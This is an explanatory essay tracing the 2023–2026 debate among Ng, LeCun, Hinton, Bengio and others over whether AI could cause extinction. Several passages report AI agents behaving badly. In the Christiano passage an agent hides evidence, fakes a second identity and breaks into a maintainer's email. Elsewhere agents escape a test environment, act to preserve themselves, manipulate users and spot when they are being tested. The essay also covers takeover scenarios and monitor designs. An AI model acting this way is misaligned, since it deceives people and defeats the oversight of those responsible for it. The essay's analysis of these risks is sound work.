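In May 2023, Bengio argued in *How Rogue AIs may Arise* that someone could build a superintelligent system with its own goals, and that it might do catastrophic harm unless those goals reliably protected people. He reasoned that brains are biological machines, so a machine can in principle have human-level intelligence. A computer with human learning abilities would surpass people, he argued, because it could copy itself and read far more, and developers already know how to train systems to pursue goals.

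Someone might build a rogue AI on purpose. Few violent people have the means to kill on a large scale, but a published recipe for such an AI would give them the means. Users had needed only a few months to find ways around ChatGPT's restrictions.

The accidental route starts with a goal that seems harmless. Bengio imagined people asking an AI to fix climate change without defining harm clearly enough, and the AI designing a virus to kill many of the people causing climate change. He compared such a system to a company. Society wants companies to provide useful things, but it tells them to maximize profit within the law, so some pollute and pay the fine, or lobby to change the law. This mismatch does more damage as a company grows more powerful.

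Bengio claimed only that a rogue AI could be built once people understood superintelligence, not that one would be. The deliberate route also doesn't depend on a theory about what goals machines would have. LeCun usually answers that engineers can give AI good objectives, but that doesn't address this case, because the problem is the person choosing the objective.

### The case against a pause

In April, before Hinton resigned, Ng and LeCun had responded to the pause letter in a video, transcribed in *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*. Ng said that asking competing laboratories and countries to slow down was not practical, and that a law forcing them to would be terrible policy. Hinton, who had not signed the letter, agreed that a pause was impractical. He said at EmTech that stopping might be rational but that it was "silly" to sign petitions for something that would not happen.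 Bengio admitted there was little hope of a pause, but thought the letter was worth signing to start a public debate.

LeCun also argued that it was too early, because no one can design seat belts before there is a car, and that future systems would not follow the same blueprint as ChatGPT. Ng expected AGI in perhaps 30 to 50 years and did not see how a half-year pause would help. In June, Bengio replied to a version of this objection that used aircraft and the Wright brothers. "I used to think exactly like this," he wrote, but he argued that a product with over 100 million users was well past the Wright brothers stage. He said governments could require licenses, audits and tests of dangerous abilities without knowing how the next system would work. This is a good answer on regulation but a weaker one on engineering, and Bengio acknowledged how difficult it was to prepare countermeasures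 for something that did not yet exist.

The two sides came closest to a direct argument over motives. LeCun said that people want to dominate because they are a social species, and that AI would have no such drive unless someone put it there. Hinton's argument about subgoals answers this, because in it machines have no inborn drives and seek control as a way to achieve whatever goal people give them. LeCun also thought it very unlikely that people clever enough to build a superintelligent system would be unable to give it good objectives.

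Bengio answered that point with an analogy from economics. A contract cannot cover every circumstance, so the other party can keep to its wording and defeat its purpose, even while fully understanding that purpose. Ng's evidence for the opposite view was that models trained to follow instructions, such as ChatGPT, were much less toxic than the earlier models they were built on. Both observations were about systems less capable than people, so neither could show how well the methods would work on more capable ones.

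Ng's last argument was that governments cannot recall a virus but can order companies to shut down their AI servers. In his testimony, Bengio described an AI that copies itself to other computers, earns money online and pays people to help it. That scenario assumes the superhuman ability that Ng thought was decades away. A simpler and more immediate problem was that an order to Meta could not shut down outsiders' copies of LLaMA, a language model they could run on their own machines. In the same video, Ng praised Meta for releasing it.

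LeCun wanted governments to regulate products but not research, and companies to test on a small scale and correct any real harm. He compared a pause to the Ottoman Empire's resistance to the printing press. Bengio most feared the moment when someone first ran a much more capable system, which could happen in a laboratory before there was a product to regulate. That case did not come up in the video. When a viewer asked why Bengio had signed, LeCun said that his friend had somewhat different political opinions and distrusted corporate control of the technology. This explanation matched much of what Bengio wrote in April, but not the argument about rogue AI that he published the next month.

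### Ng asks for an explanation

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people had signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn*. At least four of Ng's nine guests signed (Hinton and Bengio, whose names were at the top, and Goodfellow and Song), but LeCun did not.

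Within about a week, Ng (2023) responded in *Existential Risk?* that he respected Hinton and Bengio but did not understand how AI could lead to human extinction. He cited the Stanford researcher Christopher Manning, who said that a quiet majority of the field did not share the fear, and the linguist Emily Bender, who called it a distraction from harms such as discrimination and surveillance. He also quoted the investor Marc Andreessen's argument that new technologies always cause a moral panic. Ng promised to talk to people who were worried and report back.

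These objections concern who believes in the risk and the downsides of believing in it. They do not show that the reasoning behind the belief is wrong, and that reasoning is what Ng had asked for. Bengio had published his two weeks earlier. A news item in the same issue of The Batch as Ng's letter mentioned it, but the letter did not discuss it.

The complaint about distraction was stronger, especially against Hinton. In *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings* (O'Brien, 2023), Margaret Mitchell, a former leader of Google's AI ethics team, said she was upset that he had not spoken up during his years of influence at Google, even after the company forced out Timnit Gebru, who had studied the harms of language models. The complaint applies less to Bengio, who had campaigned on discrimination and autonomous weapons for years and wanted the same regulations to cover present and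 future harms.

Ng then recorded conversations with both men. He reported that he and Bengio had agreed to describe, as a next step, concrete scenarios in which AI could cause significant harm. He and Hinton agreed that AI researchers needed a rough consensus on risk, like that of climate scientists on warming. Analytics India Magazine's *Geoffrey Hinton Raises Concerns Over Profit-Driven AI Development, Urges Caution* quotes Hinton as saying that people would otherwise "cherry-pick opinions that suit their agendas", though it wrongly describes him as a supporter of the pause. Ng and Hinton hoped to begin with the question of whether language models understand what they say, and both leaned towards yes.

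That question turned out to matter less than they hoped. LeCun thought the models' understanding was superficial, and Ng thought it was real, yet they agreed about extinction. Bengio's FAQ, published later in June, came closer to the source of the disagreement. It asked readers to estimate four probabilities:

- A: within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI that a midsize company can afford.
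- B: if so, someone will deliberately give it a catastrophic goal.
- C: if so, someone will make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned by mistake.
- D: if B or C happens, existing defenses will prevent a catastrophe.

The risk is then approximately

P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D))

Suppose a reader puts A, B and C at 50 per cent each and D at 90 per cent. The result is 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.1, or nearly 4 per cent. If another reader keeps the same figures for B and C but puts A at 2 per cent and D at 99 per cent, the result is about one in 6,700. Ng gave no numbers, but his statements in April were about A and D. He said that AGI was probably decades away and that an AI would have to outsmart billions of people who did not want it to harm them. Hinton's and Bengio's examples of subgoals and bad actors mainly support B and C, which Ng could have accepted without becoming much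 more worried.

### The October dispute

By autumn Ng talked less about whether the fear was justified and more about who gained from it. In an October interview with The Australian Financial Review, he accused some large technology companies of "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction" to protect themselves from open-source rivals. SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023) reports that he thought the fear would lead governments to require licenses for AI, which would crush innovation. The same week, LeCun similarly accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of lobbying, and told Hinton and Bengio that they were helping those executives.

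Hinton replied on Twitter that Ng was describing a conspiracy of big technology companies, and that his own departure from Google to speak freely about the threat was "a data point that does not fit." The reply is convincing in Hinton's own case, since he had given up a senior post and still held an investment in Cohere, a language model company whose chief executive, Aidan Gomez, had called the fears "detached from the reality" in May. But it slightly simplifies his reasons for leaving. He had earlier also cited his age and told PBS that there was "not much" he could say now that he could not have said before.

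But Hinton's sincerity does not show that companies were sincere, and they could still use his warnings to win favorable rules. Ng answered that he was not alleging a conspiracy and knew that Hinton meant what he said, but thought that exaggerated fears were discouraging students from entering the field and encouraging bad regulation. The disagreement about licensing remained, and Ng was right that licensing threatened open release. Bengio wanted to restrict access to superhuman systems that no one had shown to be safe. He did not want to leave them to Google or OpenAI, and proposed that international organizations develop the most powerful ones.

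## Where Ng and the nine guests stand, 2024 to December 2026

By the end of 2026, Bengio and LeCun each led an organization that was trying to replace the usual way of building AI, and Hinton wanted to slow the field down. Ng's views had hardly changed since 2023. The other six guests had said much less about AI danger.

| Person | Latest documented position | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | "Significant chance" that AI exterminates humanity; slow development down | November 2026 |
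| Yoshua Bengio | More hopeful than before, because AI without goals of its own may be possible | January 2026 |
| Andrew Ng | Extinction warnings are closer to science fiction than to science | September 2026 |
| Yann LeCun | Language models are a dead end; machines with built-in guardrails can be safe | August 2025 on guardrails |
| Andrej Karpathy | AGI is about a decade away | October 2025 |
| Dawn Song | Co-wrote a call for strict rules on the most capable models | May 2024 |
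| Pieter Abbeel | Co-wrote the same call | May 2024 |
| Ian Goodfellow | Signed the one-sentence statement on extinction | May 2023 |
| Ruslan Salakhutdinov | No documented public view on extinction | – |
| Yuanqing Lin | No documented public view on extinction | – |

### Four guests sign one paper

Bengio, Hinton, Song, Abbeel and 21 others wrote *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science* in May 2024. They said companies were racing to build general systems that act on their own and might outperform people in many fields within this decade or the next. They said nobody knew how to make such systems reliably pursue the goals their makers intended. They warned, much as Bengio had in his 2023 Senate testimony, that a system with the wrong goals could copy itself and gain resources. They estimated that only 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications were about safety.

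They asked companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use, somewhat less than the even split Hinton had wanted in 2023. They wanted governments to make developers report incidents and admit outside auditors. They also wanted governments to be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable models, halt it if a model showed worrying abilities, and require security that could keep out state hackers. Developers would bear the burden of proof on whether a model was safe.

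The paper gives no probability of catastrophe. Safety research and legislation both take years, so a government that waits for proof of danger may act too late. This argument will persuade only readers who think very capable autonomous systems might come soon, which Ng and LeCun doubt.

### Hinton's numbers

Hinton put the chance of a catastrophe at about 10 per cent in 2023 and raised the figure a year later, according to Ifeng's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026) ("Hinton hits back at Jensen Huang"). In December 2024, soon after he received the Nobel Prize in Physics, he told BBC radio that the chance of extinction within 30 years was 10 to 20 per cent. Earlier that year, he had said that he instinctively put the risk above 50 per cent but gave a lower figure because other experts thought it was smaller.

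In September 2026 Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said that Hinton's predictions had all been wrong and that his figure of 10 to 20 per cent was not based on science or research. Hinton repeated the figure to The Guardian in October, but added that he was not really predicting anything. He said he wanted to convey that the danger was serious, and that nobody would get into a car with a 10 per cent chance of rolling over. He also pointed to AI agents that had recently escaped from a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

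His answer concedes part of Huang's point, because a number chosen to convey seriousness is not a measurement. Within a week, the headline of an El País interview by Alpañés (2026), *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI*, quoted Hinton as saying that he was not a "doomer" and saw a 1 per cent chance that AI would destroy us. Nothing that happened in those few days could explain a tenfold drop. In November, Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, asked him whether AI might exterminate mankind, and he gave no figure, replying, "I think there is a significant chance of that." His case for caution doesn't depend much on which figure is right, since even a 1 per cent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths.

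Hinton's view of petitions has changed more clearly. In 2023 he thought it "silly" to sign one for a pause that would not happen. In October 2025 he and Bengio signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. A year later he joined 400 scientists who wanted a global body to contain AI (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). He told Kennedy it was good that Anthropic warned people about its own technology, but he was not convinced that a careful company should race ahead in case China got there first.

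### A mother and her baby

In August 2025, at the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas, Hinton said developers should try to build something like maternal instincts into AI so that people could survive alongside machines more intelligent than themselves. He thought attempts to keep such machines submissive would fail because the machines would find ways around any control. His model was the baby that controls its mother, an example he had used in 2015 to show how poor people's odds were.

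Evolution gave mothers their instincts over millions of years, because mothers who neglected their children left fewer descendants. AI developers have no comparable process, and Hinton admitted that he did not know how to build such instincts into AI. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li objected that AI should preserve people's dignity and agency, which a baby largely lacks. A mother also overrules her child for the child's own good. Hinton would presumably reply that the alternative is worse.

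Hinton has acknowledged that training a model to behave kindly might not be enough either. He returned to this point at the Hinton Lectures, which he hosted in Toronto from 9 to 11 November 2026. The lecturer, according to AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026*, was Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training from human preferences that OpenAI used for ChatGPT. Field (2026) reports in *‘Sock puppets’* that Hinton told the audience that producing answers people like does not ensure that a system pursues the goals they intended. He said that "being intelligent and wanting what we want" are very different, and compared human supervision of a superintelligent system to a five-year-old supervising an extremely tough adult. He also said that throughout his career he and his peers had assumed that networks more intelligent than people would be a good thing.

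Christiano gave an example from an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute. An agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site for sharing software, to complete its task. When a human maintainer got in the way, the agent hid evidence of what it had done, created a second identity that posed as an ordinary user and vouched for the code, and broke into the maintainer's email. One case doesn't show how often this happens, but the agent deceived people because they were obstructing a goal someone had given it, as Hinton had predicted in his 2023 argument about subgoals.

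Christiano, who was on the stage with Hinton, was more pessimistic. According to Wells's *Driverless* (2026), he put the risk of an AI takeover within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development went on as fast as possible. He used "takeover" to mean that AI systems would make the decisions that matter and people could not stop them. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die, but a takeover could also leave people alive and powerless, so his figure does not measure the same thing as Hinton's figures for extinction.

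### LeCun's guardrails

LeCun called the maternal proposal a simplified version of what he had been saying for years. He agreed that developers should build drives such as empathy and submission to humans into AI, but he doesn't think they can do this with language models, which he considers a dead end on the way to human-level AI. He left Meta at the end of 2025 and is now executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, according to Tom Mitchell's podcast *Machine Learning*. The company raised about $1 billion in March 2026 to build an alternative to language models.

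One of LeCun's arguments against language models is that their errors accumulate. If each word that a model writes has a probability e of taking the answer off course, then

P(an answer of n words is correct) = (1 − e)^n

LeCun's argument is that a model with an error rate of 1 per cent per word will get a 100-word answer right only 37 per cent of the time. This assumes that mistakes are independent and that the model can never recover from one. Models that write out their reasoning often notice a mistake and go back, so the argument is much weaker now than when he first made it.

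He also compares amounts of data. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and receives roughly two million bytes a second through the eyes:

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2,000,000 bytes ≈ 10^14 bytes

That is about as much data as all the text used to train a large language model, and the child has learned how objects move and what happens when someone drops them. LeCun concludes that text alone will not teach a machine how the physical world works. Critics reply that children born blind also grow up intelligent, so the number of bytes cannot be what matters most. The agent in Christiano's example changed its plan when a person objected, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that systems built on language models cannot plan.

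LeCun's alternative, objective-driven AI, has a world model that predicts the results of possible actions. Instead of predicting every pixel of a video, it predicts a summary of what matters in the scene. LeCun told Mitchell that in the 1980s he already thought learning such representations was more interesting than training programs to sort things into classes. Before it acts, the system searches for the plan with the lowest total cost:

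chosen plan = the plan that minimizes (task cost + guardrail costs), given the predicted results

People set the task, and engineers fix the guardrails in advance. Suppose a kitchen robot can carry a knife past a child in 10 seconds or go around the table in 25. It gets 1 penalty point for each second and 1,000 for hitting the child. If it predicts a 5 per cent chance of a collision on the short route, that route scores 10 + 50 = 60 points and the long one scores 25, so it goes around. The robot would check its guardrails every time it planned, whatever anyone said to it, unlike a chatbot whose restrictions users can talk their way around.

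Suppose the world model is wrong and predicts a collision chance of only 1 per cent. The short route's total is then 10 + 10 = 20 points, and the robot walks past the child. The guardrail worked as the engineers wrote it, but it depends on an accurate prediction. It also covers only the harms they thought of, and a more capable planner would find more ways to follow a rule's wording while defeating its purpose. LeCun expects engineers to fix such gaps gradually, as lawmakers do, which works as long as the early mistakes are small.

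LeCun's former group at Meta tested part of the design in June 2025. V-JEPA 2 learned from more than a million hours of video and then from 62 hours of robot recordings. Robots using it picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in laboratories that were not in its training data, with success rates of about 65 to 80 per cent. The experiment supports planning with a learned world model, but it did not test whether guardrails would restrain a system more intelligent than its designers.

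### Bengio's AI without goals

Bengio would rather remove the goals. In February 2025 he and colleagues proposed what they call Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They argued that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, ways to act on the world, and goals. A system could keep the intelligence and do without most of the rest, much as an ideal scientist tries to understand something without wanting it to turn out one way or the other. It would work like this:

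1. The system collects observations. It treats a sentence from the internet as evidence that somebody wrote it, not as a fact.
2. It proposes many theories that could explain the observations, and gives each one a probability. A theory scores higher if it fits the data and if it is simple.
3. To answer a question, it asks what each theory implies and averages the answers.
4. It reports the resulting probability. It earns no reward for changing the world, so training gives it no reason to say something false in order to bring about a result.

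In symbols, steps 2 and 3 are

P(theory | data) ∝ P(data | theory) × P(theory)

P(answer | data) = sum over all theories of P(answer | theory) × P(theory | data)

Bengio wants to use such a system for research and, sooner, to supervise ordinary AI agents. Before an agent acts, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action causes harm and block the action if that probability exceeded a set limit. Suppose it assigns a probability of 90 per cent to a theory under which the risk of harm is 0.1 per cent, and 10 per cent to a rival theory under which the risk is 30 per cent. The weighted average is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.3, or about 3 per cent. With a limit of 1 per cent, the system would block the action, though it would have allowed it if it had used only the more probable theory.

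The main objection is that a very good predictor is easy to turn into an agent. Someone can ask it which action is most likely to make a company rich, carry out the answer, and ask again. Agents are also more useful to most customers, so companies have a strong commercial reason to build them even if Bengio succeeds. He and his colleagues acknowledge that people could turn their system into an agent, and they rely on laws and institutions to prevent that. Using the system as a guardrail partly answers the commercial objection, because a company could add it to the agents it already sells. But someone must still define harm, and the system's estimates must be accurate for actions that nobody has tried before.

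The paper described a design but did not test a working system. In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit with about $30 million from donors, to build such a system. In January 2026 he told Fortune that he had become much more optimistic over the previous year because he now saw a technical path, though the research behind it is still under way.

Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, which about 100 experts write with advisers from some 30 countries. Governments commissioned it after the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The report summarizes evidence but does not recommend policies. According to the 2025 edition, some experts considered loss of control over AI implausible, some considered it likely, and others thought it unlikely but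 serious enough to deserve attention. The second edition reported that models had become more likely to recognize when someone was testing them, which makes good test results weaker evidence that a model is safe.

### Ng's case, and Davos

Ng now accepts rules on applications of AI, such as medical devices or fake pornography, but opposes rules on general models. He wrote in 2024 that an electric motor can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, and that governments should regulate the bomb rather than the motor. He argues that rules on general models would protect the largest companies from open models and newcomers. A developer who has to answer for whatever strangers do with a model has good reason not to release it openly, and a start-up cannot afford the lawyers that a large company can.

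The argument became a practical one that year when California considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers who spent more than $100 million on training a model to write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down. Hinton and Bengio supported it, Ng and LeCun opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. Few newcomers train models that expensive, but many build on ones that Meta and others give away, so Ng's concern was real. The motor comparison fits AI agents less well, because a motor does not choose what to power. The agent in Christiano's example chose to lie to the maintainer, and a rule on uses might have come too late.

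Ng and Bengio argued at Davos on 22 January 2025, on a panel transcribed in dig.watch's *The Dawn of Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025). Ng hoped for superintelligence "maybe within the next few decades or hundreds of years". Bengio replied that many people thought it could take much less time. He added, as Hinton had in 2023, that digital machines would have advantages over brains even if they were only as able as humans.

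The moderator, Nicholas Thompson, said the most wrong idea in Davos was that an AI could improve itself past some threshold and let its owner dominate everyone else. Ng agreed. He said engineers had long used AI to design better chips, which then ran better AI, and that this loop was slow because even AI could not build a factory. This is a good argument about chips but a less convincing one about software, since an AI that finds a better training method can use it on existing machines. Hinton told Kennedy in November 2026 that AI systems were close to developing their own successors without human help.

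The panel also disagreed about how fast to develop AI. Ng opposed slowing down because he thought the benefits outweighed the risks. Bengio wanted regulation and massive investment in safety, and cited systems that had acted to preserve themselves and tried to manipulate users.

Ng does not appear to have changed his mind in 2026. On 17 September he told Bloomberg TV that warnings of extinction were "much more science fiction than science" (Constantin, 2026, *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*). He said that the industry was stoking fear to get publicity and shape regulation, as it had earlier in the boom. The latest wave of warnings had begun nine days before, when an Anthropic researcher resigned and, in a post that reached 150 million views, accused the company of gambling with people's lives. Constantin's publication found that people were imitating one another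 rather than coordinating. It would also be odd for a company to seek publicity through a researcher who resigns in protest.

In December 2023 Ng had told a US Senate forum that the chance of AI causing human extinction was about one in 10 million over a century. Hinton's 10 per cent is a million times higher and covers a shorter period. No policy compromise can reconcile the two estimates, because at Ng's figure almost no harm to open research is justified. The European Union has avoided choosing between them. Its AI Act lists both the misuse and accidents that worry Ng and the loss of control that he dismisses.

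### Karpathy and the quieter guests

Karpathy agrees with Ng that the industry exaggerates, though he expects AGI sooner. In October 2025 he told Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that AGI was about a decade away. He used coding agents daily and found them impressive, but nobody could yet employ one like an intern. Agents could not remember what they were taught, handled computers badly and lacked intelligence in other ways. He thought these problems were solvable but difficult. He based the ten-year estimate on intuition, after about 15 years of watching other people's predictions.

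Karpathy also revised the approach he had described to Ng in 2017, when he wanted to build a complete agent from the start. His project at OpenAI, an agent that used a keyboard and mouse on web pages, had been "way too early". It pressed keys almost at random and earned rewards too rarely to learn anything. Developers first needed a language model that could already interpret what was on the page. Karpathy now suspects that models memorize too much, and he wants to remove some of their knowledge while keeping their ability to solve problems. Hinton had treated that knowledge as evidence that machines learn better than brains.

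Karpathy expected people to lose control gradually as they handed more work to systems that fewer and fewer of them understood. His view of coding agents soon changed. In December 2025 he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer, and by January agents were writing most of his code. In March 2026 he released autoresearch, a program much like what Abbeel had hoped for in 2017. In it, an agent edits the code that trains a small language model, runs it for five minutes and keeps the change if the model improves.

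Abbeel joined Amazon in 2024 and took charge of its research on frontier models in December 2025. His signature on the Science paper is his clearest public statement about extreme risk. Song, who also signed it, has continued to measure how much AI can help attackers. In 2025 Song's group released CyberGym, which tests whether AI agents can reproduce 1,507 known flaws in real software. The best combination of agent and model reproduced about 12 per cent at first, and by early 2026 the best models exceeded 60 per cent. The same skill also helps defenders find flaws before attackers do.

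Goodfellow has worked at Google DeepMind since 2022. He signed the 2023 statement but has published no detailed argument for it. Salakhutdinov, at Carnegie Mellon, has helped build tests of AI agents that use websites. Lin founded Aibee, which sells AI to shopping centers and other physical businesses. Neither Salakhutdinov nor Lin has a documented public position on whether AI could cause human extinction.
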